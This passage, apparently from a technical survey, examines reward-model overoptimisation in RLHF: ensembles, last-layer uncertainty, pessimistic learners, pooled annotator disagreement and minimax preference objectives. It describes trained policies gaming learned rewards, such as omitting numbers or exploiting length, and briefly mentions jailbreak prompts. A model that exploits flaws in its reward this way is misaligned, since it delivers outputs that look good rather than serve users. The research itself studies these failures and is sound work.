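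The policy for factual news summaries learned a different shortcut, writing short summaries that left out numbers. This made false statements less likely but the summaries less informative. All five reward models in the ensemble gave such summaries higher rewards, and ensembles brought only small gains on this task, regardless of which seeds varied.

None of the combination rules can correct an error that all members share. If five models all overrate a long summary by about 2, the minimum is also about 2 too high. The standard deviation is close to zero, so the score looks highly reliable even though every model is wrong.

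### Why the spread is not a confidence bound

Unlike a valid confidence set, an ensemble isn't guaranteed to contain the true reward with a known probability. It contains a few rewards that one training procedure happened to reach, and their spread can be far smaller than the real uncertainty.

In the four-response problem of Zhu and colleagues, one unlucky comparison gave response A a fitted reward of 1.46 instead of −0.9. Fitting a linear reward to this data has a single best solution, so every seed would lead to the same weights. Five ensemble members would all give A a score of 1.46, with zero spread, so every rule for combining their scores would choose A. The confidence set avoided A by subtracting a penalty of 2.00.

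The spread among the ensemble members can also be arbitrary where the data contain no information. If the compared responses never differ in some feature, training leaves that feature's weight at its random starting value. The members' scores then differ by an amount that depends on how widely the programmer scattered the starting weights. In real reward models, the features also change during training, so the spread combines effects that are hard to separate.

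Changing the seed also doesn't simulate a new sample of labels, since every member learns from the same noisy labels. A developer could train each member on a random resample of the comparisons, which would capture some of this noise but probably make the individual models worse.

Even under ideal conditions, the minimum of five models' scores is a weak lower bound on the true reward. If the true reward of a response behaved like a sixth draw from the same distribution as the five scores, it would be the lowest of the six, and so below the ensemble's minimum, with probability 1/6, or 17%. Reducing this to 5% would take 19 models. The calculation applies to a response picked at random, but policy training searches for responses with a high combined score. Among those, the minimum will exceed the true reward more often.

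Earlier research cited by Eisenstein and colleagues found that ensembles measure uncertainty well near the boundary between two classes but underestimate it far from their training data. A policy moves away from that data as it is trained.

*Uncertainty-Aware Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF* (2026) replaces the spread with prediction intervals that do have a coverage guarantee. Its reward model estimates several quantiles of the reward for each response and uses the median as the score and the width of the interval as the uncertainty. The guarantee comes from conformal prediction, which adjusts intervals on held-out examples until they contain a chosen share of outcomes. The standard guarantee covers new examples from the same distribution as the held-out ones. This condition fails as the policy moves away from the data, so the intervals may be too narrow when accurate uncertainty estimates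 matter most.

### Cheaper ensembles

An ensemble of five 7-billion-parameter reward models holds 35 billion parameters in memory during policy training and scores every response five times. A developer could use the same memory for one much larger reward model, which would also reduce overoptimisation.

In *Uncertainty-Penalized Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with Diverse Reward LoRA Ensembles*, Zhai, Zhang and colleagues (2024) use low-rank adaptation (LoRA) to reduce the number of parameters an ensemble needs. LoRA freezes a pretrained model and trains a small correction to its weights, written as the product of two thin matrices. Five ensemble members can then share one frozen model. For the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2, the corrections came to 1.25% of the parameters.

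The members were too similar, so Zhai and colleagues added a term to the training loss to make them differ. They stack one of the thin matrices from every member and reward a high nuclear norm (the sum of the stack's singular values) relative to the stack's overall size. This ratio rises as the members use more distinct directions. If two members each had a single row of length 1, it would be 1 for identical rows and 1.41 for perpendicular ones.

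With Llama 2 on the dialogue data, one fully fine-tuned reward model predicted 68.5% of people's choices, a plain LoRA ensemble 71.0%, and the diversified ensemble 72.0%. On TL;DR with a much smaller model, the diversity term made no difference to accuracy, but it made the ensemble's spread a better warning of overoptimisation. The plain ensemble's spread rose steeply until the KL divergence reached about 50, so it could barely distinguish good summaries from those of overoptimised policies at higher divergences. The diversified ensemble's spread rose gradually throughout.

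Zhai and colleagues subtract a multiple of the ensemble's standard deviation from its mean reward, after correcting for the average standard deviation so far. On TL;DR, this penalty eliminated the overoptimisation that occurred with the mean alone, and the policy reached a higher gold score. They concede that the penalty can also keep the policy from good responses near the data.

Another design uses even less compute by having members share everything except the final linear layer. *UMM-RM* (2025) cites a comparison in which LoRA ensembles protected better against overoptimisation than these ensembles did. This fits the evidence from pretraining seeds, since members that share more of the network have fewer ways to differ.

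### Estimating uncertainty from one model's last layer

Zhang, Ton and colleagues (2024), in *Overcoming Reward Overoptimization via Adversarial Policy Optimization with Lightweight Uncertainty Estimation*, do without an ensemble. They take a finished reward model and use its last-layer activations e(x, a) as the features of a response. The uncertainty of its score is

b · √[e(x, a)ᵀ M⁻¹ e(x, a)]

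where M adds up e eᵀ over all responses in the preference data, plus a small multiple of the identity matrix, and b sets the size of the confidence region. A response has high uncertainty when its activations point in a direction that was rare in the data. This is nearly the width from pessimistic maximum likelihood, applied to features that the network has learned. The developer computes M⁻¹ once, and each response then needs about as many multiplications as M has entries. With 4,096 features that is around 17 million, far less than a second reward model would need.

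The bound behind the formula assumes an infinitely wide network and includes a constant that the method drops. M is also built from the responses themselves, whereas Zhu and colleagues build their matrix from the differences between compared responses. If annotators always compared two responses of equal length, some pairs long and others short, the labels would contain no direct information about how length affects the reward. But M would still include many long and short responses, so the formula could give low uncertainty about length.

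Zhang and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter reward model on labels from a 13-billion-parameter gold model, then checked the uncertainty estimate against the gold model. As PPO continued, the estimated uncertainty rose along with the gap between the learned and gold rewards. An ensemble of three 3-billion-parameter models, which uses roughly the same memory, tracked the gap poorly on TL;DR, and increasing the ensemble to five models didn't help.

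Zhang and colleagues' training method, AdvPO, applies the uncertainty to the policy's average features instead of penalising each response separately. It also measures reward relative to a set of good reference responses. These choices resemble the policy-level penalty and the reference vector in pessimistic maximum likelihood. Zhang and colleagues prove that AdvPO is less conservative than a penalty on each response.

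They then trained reward models on human preferences and had GPT-4 and human labellers compare the final policies. The table gives AdvPO's wins, ties and losses in per cent:

| Opponent | Dialogue | TL;DR |
|---|---|---|
| PPO without an uncertainty penalty | 31 / 49 / 20 | 75 / 7 / 18 |
| PPO with the same reference responses | 35.5 / 39.5 / 25 | 55 / 6 / 39 |
| Last-layer penalty on each response | 36 / 39.5 / 24.5 | 67 / 3 / 30 |
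| Ensemble of three 3-billion-parameter models | 43 / 26.5 / 30.5 | 77 / 3 / 20 |
| LoRA ensemble of five | 65.5 / 15.5 / 19 | 84 / 0 / 16 |

Much of AdvPO's advantage over PPO on TL;DR comes from the reference responses. Its lead shrinks from 57 points to 16 when PPO also uses the reference responses. The remaining lead is better evidence for the uncertainty estimate.

AdvPO beat both ensemble methods by at least as much as it beat PPO with no uncertainty penalty, which suggests that the ensemble penalties added nothing here and that the LoRA version made results worse. The comparison is indirect, and the ensembles' 3-billion-parameter members were weaker reward models than the single 7-billion-parameter one. The result still conflicts with the gains that Zhai and colleagues report for LoRA ensembles, so those gains may depend on careful tuning.

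### Making the members differ on purpose

Changing the random seed doesn't reliably make reward models disagree about a particular error, but a developer who suspects the error can train them to disagree about it. *Robust Preference Optimization through Reward Model Distillation* does this for length. It draws five subsets from one set of comparisons, choosing them so that people preferred the longer summary in 20%, 40%, 50%, 60% or 80% of pairs. A reward model trained on each subset scores length differently.

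They transfer the rewards to a policy by distillation, which means training one model to reproduce another's outputs. For two responses to a prompt, training minimises the squared error between the gap in the policy's implicit reward (the same one as in DPO) and the gap in the reward model's scores. The pairs don't need labels. To be cautious, they aim for the policy with the best worst-case advantage over the reference policy across the five rewards. In practice, they match whichever reward model currently has the smallest squared error and add a forward KL penalty.

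This shortcut has the same convexity problem as DPO with a fine-tuning loss. The shortcut relies on a theorem that the best cautious policy is always the ideal policy for one of the reward models, but this can fail for a finite set of reward models. Suppose the reference policy gives three responses equal probability, one reward model gives 1 to the first response only, and another gives 1 to the second only. With β = 1, the ideal policy for either model has a worst-case value of −0.24, while keeping the reference policy has a value of 0. The practical method may therefore be less cautious than its stated objective.

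The experiments used TL;DR data relabelled with an oracle reward model, and varied how often the longer summary won in the training set, from 20% to 80% of pairs. Distillation, particularly with pessimism, did about as well as DPO when the data had no added bias, and significantly better when bias was added.

Taking the worst case over a set of reward models offers no protection if none of them is close to the true reward. If the models are too varied, almost any change to the policy scores badly under at least one of them. The method also requires the developer to know which bias to vary. Length is an obvious candidate after the TL;DR results, but few people would have thought in advance to vary how often the preferred answers were lists.

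### Whether the gains hold for newer models

The largest reward models in the ensemble experiments of 2023 and early 2024 had 7 billion parameters, and most were far smaller. Larger reward models make fewer errors, which may leave less for an ensemble to correct. They may also share more of their errors. On TL;DR, the gap between a model's own estimate of its improvement and the estimates of models from other pretraining runs didn't disappear as the models grew from 220 million to 3 billion parameters.

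More recent work still treats overoptimisation as unsolved. *Towards Reliable, Uncertainty-Aware Alignment* (2025) builds reward uncertainty into policy training, estimating it either with an ensemble or by prompting a language model. *RewardUQ* (2026) compares existing uncertainty-aware reward models in one framework and examines how architecture and training settings affect the quality of their uncertainty estimates. The mixed results for LoRA ensembles suggest that better uncertainty estimates don't guarantee a better policy.

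It is uncertain whether using five seeds would improve a current reward model about as much as Coste and colleagues measured. The negative finding is the most likely to carry over, because newer reward models are still trained on shared labels and largely similar pretraining text, and adding seeds does not change that.

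## When annotators disagree: whose reward the guarantee is about

The guarantees for pessimistic maximum likelihood and χPO limit the loss under one reward, which is assumed to have generated all the labels. Reward-model ensembles try to estimate the same single reward. But developers collect comparisons from many people and usually fit one reward function, the pooled reward, to all the comparisons. If those people want different things, a guarantee about the pooled reward can hold while the policy serves some of them badly.

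### A mild majority and a strong minority

Suppose 80% of annotators value response a over response b by 1, and the other 20% value b over a by 5. Each person chooses according to a Bradley–Terry model with their own reward, so someone in the majority picks a 73.1% of the time and someone in the minority 0.7% of the time. Overall, a wins

0.8 × 0.731 + 0.2 × 0.007 = 58.6%

of comparisons. The pooled reward therefore puts a ahead by log(0.586/0.414), or about 0.35. But the average of people's own valuations is 0.8 × 1 − 0.2 × 5 = −0.2, which puts b ahead.

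More data narrows the confidence interval around the pooled gap. With 50 comparisons, the 95% interval runs from about −0.21 to 0.91, which barely includes the average gap of −0.2. With 10,000, it runs from 0.31 to 0.39. A pessimistic learner with that much data chooses a, and its guarantee holds because a is better under the pooled reward. After 14 comparisons, the standard error is already smaller than the 0.55 difference between the pooled gap and the average gap. From then on, pooling is the larger source of error, and an uncertainty penalty doesn't address it.

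The other two remedies do no better. If the reference policy gives both responses equal probability and β is 0.1, then with unlimited data DPO produces response a 97% of the time and χPO produces it 88% of the time. The chi-squared penalty makes the shift towards a smaller but doesn't reverse it. Five reward models trained on the 10,000 comparisons with different seeds would all put a ahead by about 0.35, so even the lowest of their estimates of a's lead would still favour a.

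In *Distributional Preference Learning*, Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023) describe a hypothetical company that trains a chatbot for college applicants on its customers' feedback. Most customers have high incomes and prefer answers that leave out the Pell Grant, a US aid programme for low-income students. The chatbot learns to mention it less, which helps most users slightly but badly hurts the students who need the grant to afford college.

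The average isn't obviously the right standard either. It requires comparing one person's utilities with another's, and in a Bradley–Terry model the size of a utility gap reflects only how consistently someone chooses. A careful annotator with a mild preference can look the same as one with a strong preference. Siththaranjan and colleagues also warn that catering to the people with the most extreme preferences could be dangerous. But a developer who wants to maximise the average can't learn it from these labels.

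### What pooled fitting recovers

Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that if annotators compare random pairs and the data are unlimited, the pooled reward ranks responses by their Borda count, which is a response's average win rate against the other responses. The fit adjusts each reward until the predicted average win rate matches the observed one, apart from a small effect of regularisation, so responses that win more often get higher rewards.

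The pooled ranking barely reflects how strongly people prefer one response to another. If the minority valued b over a by 50 instead of 5, a's win rate would fall only from 58.6% to 58.5%, while the average valuation would move from −0.2 to −9.2. The ranking matches average utility when differences between people act like independent noise with the same well-behaved distribution for every response. It can fail to match when some responses divide people more than others.

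The pooled reward can misrank options even when a majority agrees with the average on every pair. Suppose a beats both b and c in 51% of comparisons, and b beats c in 99%. The average win rate is 51% for a and 74% for b, so the pooled reward puts b first, although most people prefer a to b.

No method can recover the average from anonymous labels. If everyone valued a over b by 0.35, the labels would look the same as those from the 80/20 population, but the average would favour a, whereas in the 80/20 population it favours b. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove a version of this for annotators who always pick the response they value more. Shirali, Nasr-Esfahany and colleagues (2025), in *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences*, extend it to any continuous model of choice.

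Shirali and colleagues also show that DPO's ranking depends on which responses annotators happened to compare. In their example, two equally large groups rate three responses:

| Response | Group A | Group B | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 6 | 3 | 4.5 |
| Second | 1 | 9 | 5 |
| Third | 4 | 4 | 4 |

The first two responses appear equally often in the data. If the third makes up 2% of the sampled responses, DPO ranks the second response highest, in line with the average. If it makes up 4%, DPO ranks the first response highest. This happens even with unlimited data and full coverage, so it is a different problem from the one pessimism addresses.

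The same researchers checked how common such reversals might be in real opinion data. They estimated rewards for political groups from 1,519 questions in 19 Pew Research Center surveys and calculated Borda rankings under different sampling distributions. The ranking could change on 306 questions, and the top answer on 136. For half of the 306, moving less than 23% of the probability between answers was enough to change the ranking.

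Pooling can also favour a compromise that nobody likes much. Dumoulin, Johnson and colleagues (2023), in *A density estimation perspective on learning from pairwise human preferences*, simulated one annotator who likes iced coffee and another who likes hot coffee. A model trained on their combined choices favoured lukewarm coffee. They then trained a language model on 32,768 comparisons from two synthetic annotators, one favouring short sentences and the other long ones. The model produced medium-length sentences much more often than a model of either annotator's preferred text.

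When a single synthetic annotator liked both short and long sentences, the trained model produced both. Pooled fitting can therefore recover one person's varied tastes if the model of how that person chooses is correct, but it wrongly treats labels from several people as if they came from one. Dumoulin and colleagues separated the two coffee drinkers without knowing who gave which label, but the same approach failed on the language model.

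A mixture of Bradley–Terry models is generally not a Bradley–Terry model, and some mixtures produce cyclic majorities. This undermines the theory as well as the choice of target, because the χPO proof of Huang and colleagues requires that one of the candidate rewards generate the true choice probabilities. A reward gap of 0.35 does so exactly when a and b are the only responses, but with more responses there may be no such reward.

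### Statistical uncertainty is not disagreement

More data would remove statistical uncertainty, but it would only help us measure disagreement more precisely, because disagreement is a real difference between people. In the 80/20 example with 10,000 comparisons, the standard error of the pooled gap is about 0.02, while the standard deviation of the gap across annotators is 2.4.

Most uncertainty penalties respond only to the first quantity, doubt from limited data. *RewardUQ*, for instance, bases its confidence bounds on this doubt and treats the split in people's choices as randomness in the Bradley–Terry model. If a and b each win half of many comparisons, the estimated gap is zero with a narrow interval. This result could mean that every annotator is indifferent, or that half strongly prefer a and half strongly prefer b.

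The spread of an ordinary ensemble has the same limitation. *Towards Reliable, Uncertainty-Aware Alignment* reports that ten reward models trained on the same data scored the same responses differently. It interprets this as meaningful variance in learned preferences, but attributes it to causes such as limited data and randomness in training. Neither cause depends on which annotators gave which labels. Training each member on a random resample of the comparisons wouldn't help much, since the members' gaps in the example would still differ by only about 0.02.

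The spread is still a moderately good warning of mistakes about one judge's preferences. *Can You Trust Your Preference Models?* (2026) tested a five-member ensemble against labels from a single artificial judge. The ensemble was right on 92.0% of comparisons in the tenth where its members disagreed least, and on 59.4% in the tenth where they disagreed most. A randomly chosen error had a larger spread than a randomly chosen correct prediction about 67% of the time. Because the test used only one judge, it can't show whether the spread also detects disagreement between people.

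The random label flips that Coste and colleagues used don't model disagreement either, because they weaken every preference equally and never reverse one.

In a dataset of harm ratings, *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) found that inconsistent annotators tended to be more permissive, so even their inconsistency didn't behave like random flips. Leaving out the most inconsistent annotators changed the majority verdict on 18.6% of prompts. Demographic, ideological and psychological traits explained little of the inconsistency, so it wasn't a proxy for disagreement between groups.

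A developer can build an ensemble of reward models that represents disagreement. *Pairwise Calibrated Rewards for Pluralistic Alignment* (2025) chooses the models so that their votes match the split among annotators. If 60% of people prefer a response, about 60% of the models should too. The resulting models had clearly different preferences. *Uncertainty-Aware Reward Discounting for Mitigating Reward Hacking* (2026) separately measures statistical uncertainty, using the spread among value estimates, and disagreement, using the variance among human ratings. It then lowers an action's score for either one.

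Lowering a response's score because annotators disagree is a different kind of decision from lowering it because there is too little data. Penalising disagreement favours responses that nobody minds over responses that some people need and others mildly dislike, and more labels would not make that choice less contentious.

### Rare responses and small shares of prompts

Pessimism can also disadvantage a minority when the pooled estimates are right. Suppose a response that the minority favours has an estimated average value of 0.60, based on 25 comparisons, and another response has 0.50, based on 400. Subtracting a penalty of 1/√n, where n is the number of comparisons, gives scores of 0.40 and 0.45, so the learner picks the second response. Any pessimistic learner can pass over a better response because it has little data, and this hurts the people who prefer such responses.

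χPO's limit on probability ratios has a similar effect. At the 21-fold limit from the earlier example, a response that the reference policy gives 1% of the time can't exceed 21%, however much people like it.

Some evidence suggests that minority-favoured responses are rare. According to *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (2025), the candidate responses in existing preference datasets are too alike for standard methods to learn people's differing preferences, even when they come from several models. Prompting a model to produce more varied candidates significantly improved learning of under-served preferences. *Offline Clustering of Preference Learning with Active-data Augmentation* (2025) also treats poorly represented preferences as a central difficulty and collects extra comparisons where the fixed data are thin.

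Collecting more comparisons fixes this problem, but not the one caused by pooling. In the example, 20 more comparisons of the rare response would raise its cautious score to 0.451, just enough for the learner to choose it. The penalty on rare responses is therefore likely to be the main problem when data are scarce and people largely agree. Pooling becomes the main problem once data are plentiful and people disagree about the same responses.

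A separate problem arises when a minority asks different questions, such as questions in a less common language or about a benefit that few people claim. The theorems bound the average loss over all prompts, relative to the best policy. If that average is at most ε, the average loss on a group of prompts with share p can still be as large as ε/p, because the policy might lose nothing on the rest. With ε = 0.01 and p = 2%, this is 0.5, half the range of a reward that runs from 0 to 1.

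Protecting such prompts through an average bound takes far more comparisons than bounding their loss separately. Keeping their loss below 0.1 through the average alone requires ε = 0.002. Since the bound shrinks like 1/√n, this takes 2,500 times as many comparisons as keeping the average loss below 0.1. A separate bound for these prompts would take only about 50 times as many, because 2% of all comparisons concern them.

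The ε/p limit applies to prompts and does not carry over to people who share the same prompts. In the 80/20 example, choosing a instead of b lowers average utility by 0.2. Dividing by the minority's 20% share would give a maximum loss of 1 for each of them, but they each lose 5. The average falls by only 0.2 because the majority gain 1 each, which offsets most of the minority's loss. Even a policy that maximises average utility exactly can leave some people much worse off.

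### What a minority gains from caution

Many reward errors hurt everyone. Suppose an overrated response c is worth 4 less than a to every annotator. Both groups are then 4 better off with a pessimistic learner that returns to a than with a greedy learner that picks c, although the minority would get 5 more from b than from a.

The benefit can be large if training would otherwise go badly wrong. In the test by Huang and colleagues, DPO with a small β produced nearly worthless summaries, which are unlikely to suit any group, and χPO avoided them. At the standard setting the two methods tied, so there was no large common benefit to weigh against any harm to minorities.

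A penalty also keeps the policy near the reference policy, which may still give responses that a minority favours. In the 80/20 example, DPO with β = 0.1 gives b 3% of the time and χPO gives it 12% of the time, while an unpenalised learner would never give it. This helps the minority only if the reference policy produces such responses.

How much of the minority's preference the policy keeps depends on β. *Diverse Preference Learning for Capabilities and Alignment* (2025) proves that standard RLHF and DPO can amplify majority preferences by several orders of magnitude. If a wins 80% of comparisons and the reference policy gives a and b equally often, a KL-penalised policy with β = 1 also gives a 80% of the time. With β = 0.1, those 4-to-1 odds become 4¹⁰ to 1, or about a million to one. χPO lowers the odds only to about 140,000 to one, because a is already common and the limit on raising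 its probability has little effect.

The paper traces the amplification to two effects of the KL penalty, which keeps responses likely under the reference policy and keeps the policy varied. A single β controls both effects. The paper proposes weighting them separately, so that a developer can preserve variety without also holding the policy closer to the reference.

Staying near the reference policy can make a wrong pooled ranking more harmful. *Distortion of AI Alignment* (2025) constructs cases where the response with the highest average utility also has the highest fitted reward, so an unconstrained learner would choose it. A limit on KL divergence from the reference policy rules that response out. The learner must then choose between two others, which the fitted reward ranks in the wrong order, and can get exponentially less average utility than the best policy within the limit. The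 exponent grows as annotators' choices become more sensitive to differences in utility. It remains open how large the loss can be when the compared responses come from the reference policy itself, as the guarantees for χPO require.

Combining several kinds of caution can also make training too conservative. In *Learning a Pessimistic Reward Model in RLHF* (2025), a KL penalty helped policies trained on an ordinary reward model but lowered the win rate of those trained on a pessimistic one. According to the paper, the penalty excluded good policies far from the reference. Some of those policies might serve a minority better, but the reported win rates aren't broken down by group.

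### Estimating a spread of utilities

Siththaranjan and colleagues propose distributional preference learning (DPL), which gives each response a distribution of utilities instead of a single score. The distribution is meant to represent hidden context, their term for anything that influences a label but isn't available to the reward model, such as an annotator's identity or random mistakes. DPL doesn't represent uncertainty due to limited data, so the distribution's spread needn't shrink to zero as the dataset grows.

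One version gives each response a normal distribution with mean μ and standard deviation s. It assumes that the utilities of two responses vary independently, so the probability that a beats b is

Φ[(μ_a − μ_b) / √(s_a² + s_b²)]

where Φ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution. A second version divides utility into evenly spaced levels and learns how likely each response is to fall at each level. Both versions are fitted by maximum likelihood, like an ordinary reward model.

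Comparing a response with only one other can't show how much annotators' rewards for it vary, but comparing it with several provides some evidence. For example, suppose one opponent's mean reward is 1 lower than the response's and another's is 1 higher, and both opponents have a standard deviation of 0.5. If the response's own standard deviation is 0.5, it beats the weaker opponent 92% of the time and the stronger one 8% of the time. If its standard deviation is 3, those rates are 63% and 37%. Divisive responses have win rates closer to 50% against both weaker and stronger opponents, but so do responses that people judge carelessly.

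To test DPL, Siththaranjan and colleagues used the assistant dialogues of Bai and colleagues. Annotators had judged about half of the comparisons on helpfulness and half on harmlessness, but the reward models' input didn't include which criterion applied. The researchers then used the reward models to score safe and harmful answers to jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to trick a model into giving a harmful answer. The table shows how often each reward model scored the harmful answer higher, and how well it predicted people's choices on the helpfulness data.

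| Score used | Training labels | Harmful answer preferred | Helpfulness accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary reward | Helpfulness | 52.4% | 72.6% |
| Ordinary reward | Harmlessness | 3.7% | 49.5% |
| Ordinary reward | Both | 25.1% | 68.2% |
| Normal DPL, mean | Both | 30.5% | 68.4% |
| Normal DPL, 0.01-quantile | Both | 20.3% | 66.4% |
| Levels DPL, mean | Both | 32.1% | 66.2% |
| Levels DPL, 0.01-quantile | Both | 13.4% | 66.2% |

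The 0.01-quantile is the utility that a response falls below only 1% of the time. In the normal version it equals μ − 2.33s, so it penalises responses that receive conflicting labels. Harmful answers to jailbreaks often receive them, because they are good by the standard of helpfulness and bad by the standard of harmlessness. Using this quantile instead of an ordinary reward nearly halved the rate of harmful choices at best, and lowered helpfulness accuracy by about two points.

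DPL also detected the mixture. When trained on helpfulness labels alone, the normal version attributed 89% of the variation in utility to the responses themselves, compared with 77% for harmlessness labels alone and 53% for both together. The version with levels gave lower figures (63%, 53% and 41%), so the absolute values depend on the model, but in both versions the share was clearly lowest for the combined data.

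These results compare two labelling instructions rather than two groups of people, and the researchers scored prepared pairs of answers without training a policy. For groups of people, the effect of a low quantile is harder to predict because it can depend on which answer's utility is set to zero. In the 80/20 grant example, let a be the answer that omits the grant. If including the grant has zero utility for everyone, omitting it is worth 1 to most people and −5 to the rest, so the low quantile for omitting it is −5 and the learner includes the grant. If omitting the grant has zero utility for everyone instead, including it is worth −1 to most people and 5 to the rest, so the low quantile for including it is −1 and the learner omits the grant.

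Comparisons determine only differences in utility, so they fit both descriptions equally well. DPL estimates spread by assuming that the two utilities vary independently, which is false when one person's circumstances determine both. Using a low quantile can therefore protect a minority from a response that harms it, or deny the minority a response that the majority mildly dislikes.

The normal version has a related weakness. Multiplying all means and standard deviations by the same number leaves every predicted choice unchanged, as does adding a constant to all the means. *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance* (Fang, Han and colleagues, 2026) solves this by also asking whether each response exceeds a low and a high quality threshold. Suppose the thresholds are −1 and 1. If a response passes the low one 84% of the time and the high one 16% of the time, its mean is 0 and its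 standard deviation is about 1. If the figures are 69% and 31%, the mean is still 0 but the standard deviation is about 2.

Their method predicted preferences better than the alternatives on four datasets with divided labels, and it improved the trained policies. But the threshold labels came from other reward models or language-model judges, so the estimated spread may partly reflect those models rather than the population. Ranking responses by a low quantile doesn't require the extra labels, since neither of the two changes affects that ranking. The labels matter when a developer uses the size of the spread, for example by subtracting a fixed multiple of the variance.

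### What annotator information adds

Shirali and colleagues prove that no method in a broad class, which includes most practical ones, can reliably estimate the variance between groups from anonymous labels. DPL gets around this only by making assumptions about the shape and independence of the utilities. But knowing which labels came from the same person makes a large difference, even if nothing else about that person is known.

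In the 80/20 population, a randomly chosen person who compares a and b twice, with independent errors, picks a both times with probability 42.8%. If everyone had the same pooled preference, the probability would be 34.4%. The overall win rate is the same in both populations, but we can distinguish them if we know which labels came from the same person. Shirali and colleagues use this information to estimate the variance and correct DPO's loss. In a small simulation, the correction moved the policy closer to the one that maximises average reward.

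If every group labels every pair once, a developer with enough data can recover the average reward exactly by keeping only the unanimous decisions. Suppose each panel has four majority annotators, whose reward gap between a and b is 1, and one minority annotator, whose gap is −5. Under the Bradley–Terry model, the log-odds that a unanimous panel chose a instead of b equal the sum of the five gaps, 4 × 1 − 5 = −1. Dividing by five gives the true average, −0.2. However, such a panel agrees on only 0.7% of comparisons. Shirali and colleagues prove that, with more than three groups, no consistent loss that trains the policy directly can use the other comparisons.

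One experiment tested unanimous labels on an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model, using three simulated groups that preferred long, short or medium-length text. A reward model trained on anonymous labels agreed with the average reward on 89.6% of test pairs, compared with 93.9% for one trained on unanimous labels. For DPO, the figures were 67.4% and 71.7%. The experiment kept drawing labels until the three groups agreed, so the results don't reflect the loss of data from discarding disagreements. Fitting a separate reward for each group avoids discarding data but requires knowing which group each annotator belongs to.

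### No measurements by group so far

A search for work from 2025 and 2026 found no test of pessimistic maximum likelihood, χPO or seed ensembles that reports results by annotator group. The closest match was *SharedRep-RLHF* (2025), which reports separate majority and minority results on film reviews, at several minority shares. But it compares two methods designed for groups, so it doesn't show how pessimism affects either group.

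The existing tests of the three remedies can't fill this gap. Coste and colleagues score every policy with one gold reward model, and Huang and colleagues use one language model as the judge. Such a test could show an improvement even if a method helped the majority and hurt the minority. *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* introduces a dataset of individual preferences from people around the world. A developer could train policies on it with and without each penalty and compare how much each group gains.

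## Preferences that no single reward can represent

When annotators disagree, the pooled reward still ranks the responses, but the order can be wrong. In some populations, no ranking matches the majority preference on every pair. Suppose three equally large groups rank responses a, b and c from best to worst, one as abc, another as bca and the last as cab. Two thirds of people then prefer a to b, two thirds prefer b to c, and two thirds prefer c to a.

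Suppose annotators prefer a to b, b to c and c to a, each 67% of the time. No reward function can score a above b, b above c and c above a. If annotators compare each pair equally often, the best Bradley–Terry fit gives all three responses the same reward. It therefore predicts a 50% win rate for every pair, and more data doesn't change this. DPO would return the reference policy unchanged.

A general preference model directly estimates how likely one response is to beat another, without assigning rewards. Ye and colleagues built one by fine-tuning a language model to pick the better of two responses to a prompt. They compared it with a Bradley–Terry reward model trained from the same starting model on the same data. On the reasoning questions in RewardBench, a public test of such models, the general preference model was more accurate than the reward model, scoring 80.7% versus 74.2% with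 2 billion parameters and 94.8% versus 87.8% with 8 billion. On chat and safety questions, the two models were within two percentage points of each other.

This doesn't show that people's preferences run in cycles, because reading two answers side by side may make errors easier to spot. Ye and colleagues also point out that Bradley–Terry models predict only about 70% of choices. But even a perfect model would predict only 70% of choices if annotators picked the better response that often.

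### The policy least beaten by any rival

Without rewards, "best policy" needs a new definition. The usual choice is the minimax winner, the policy whose lowest win rate against any rival policy is as high as possible:

π_MW = the policy π that maximises [minimum over π′ of P(π beats π′)]

In the cycle, a policy that always gives a does worst against a rival that always gives c, winning 33% of comparisons. A policy that gives each response a third of the time wins exactly half of its comparisons against every rival. Against a rival that always gives a, for instance, its win rate is 50% when it gives a, 33% when it gives b and 67% when it gives c, which averages to 50%. No policy can guarantee more than half, since a rival could copy it, so the even mix is the minimax winner.

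The duality gap measures how far a policy falls short of this. Let ℓ(π, π′) = 2P(π beats π′) − 1, which runs from −1 for certain defeat to 1 for certain victory. The gap is

DG(π) = max over π′ of ℓ(π′, π) − min over π′ of ℓ(π, π′)

One side's margin is always the negative of the other's, so the gap is twice the margin of the strongest rival. The gap is 0 for the even mix and 2/3 for always giving *a*.

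### Covering the winner is not enough

Under a Bradley–Terry model, χPO needs the data to cover only the comparison policy. Huang and colleagues prove that covering a single policy is not enough for general preferences. They construct two problems that differ only in the annotators' preferences. Each has a minimax winner whose probabilities are never more than twice the reference policy's. Yet every algorithm has an expected duality gap of at least 1/8 on one of the two problems, however large the dataset.

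Their example has one prompt and four responses. The reference policy gives a and b half the time each, and never gives c or d. Every pair ties except some that involve d:

| Comparison | Problem 1 | Problem 2 |
|---|---|---|
| a against d | Tie | d always wins |
| b against d | d always wins | Tie |
| c against d | c always wins | d always wins |

Always giving a is a minimax winner in Problem 1, and always giving b is one in Problem 2. The dataset contains only ties between a and b, so it looks the same in both problems. A learner that chooses a loses every comparison with d in Problem 2, and a learner that chooses b loses every comparison with d in Problem 1. Choosing d also fails in Problem 1, because c beats d.

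The published figure of 1/8 is conservative. Direct calculation on this example gives a gap of 1/2, which a learner can achieve on both problems by choosing b half the time and c and d a quarter of the time each. A gap of 1/2 means some rival wins 62.5% of comparisons.

Single-policy coverage fails here because whether a policy is a minimax winner depends on its results against every rival, including rivals that give responses nobody has compared. A policy's average reward, by contrast, depends only on its own responses, so data about those responses are enough to estimate it.

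### Covering the winner against every rival

The natural fix is unilateral coverage, which requires the data to cover the minimax winner paired with every other policy. According to *Corruption-robust Offline Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning From Human Feedback* (2026), this condition is necessary and sufficient for meaningful guarantees in two-player zero-sum games, which include this problem.

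Huang and colleagues measure it by the largest value of

[π(a|x)/π_ref(a|x)] · [π_MW(b|x)/π_ref(b|x)]

over all policies π, prompts x and responses a and b. Suppose the reference policy gives the three responses in the cycle probabilities of 0.50, 0.45 and 0.05. The winner's own largest ratio is 6.7, but the unilateral coefficient is 133, because a rival could always give the rare response. The coefficient is never smaller than the largest ratio of any policy in the class. For long text it therefore brings back the all-policy coverage that pessimism was meant to avoid.

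Ye and colleagues give a pessimistic method under this kind of condition. It fits a preference function P̂ by maximum likelihood, then forms a confidence set of every candidate P for which

Σ (P − P̂)² ≤ log(|𝒫|/δ)

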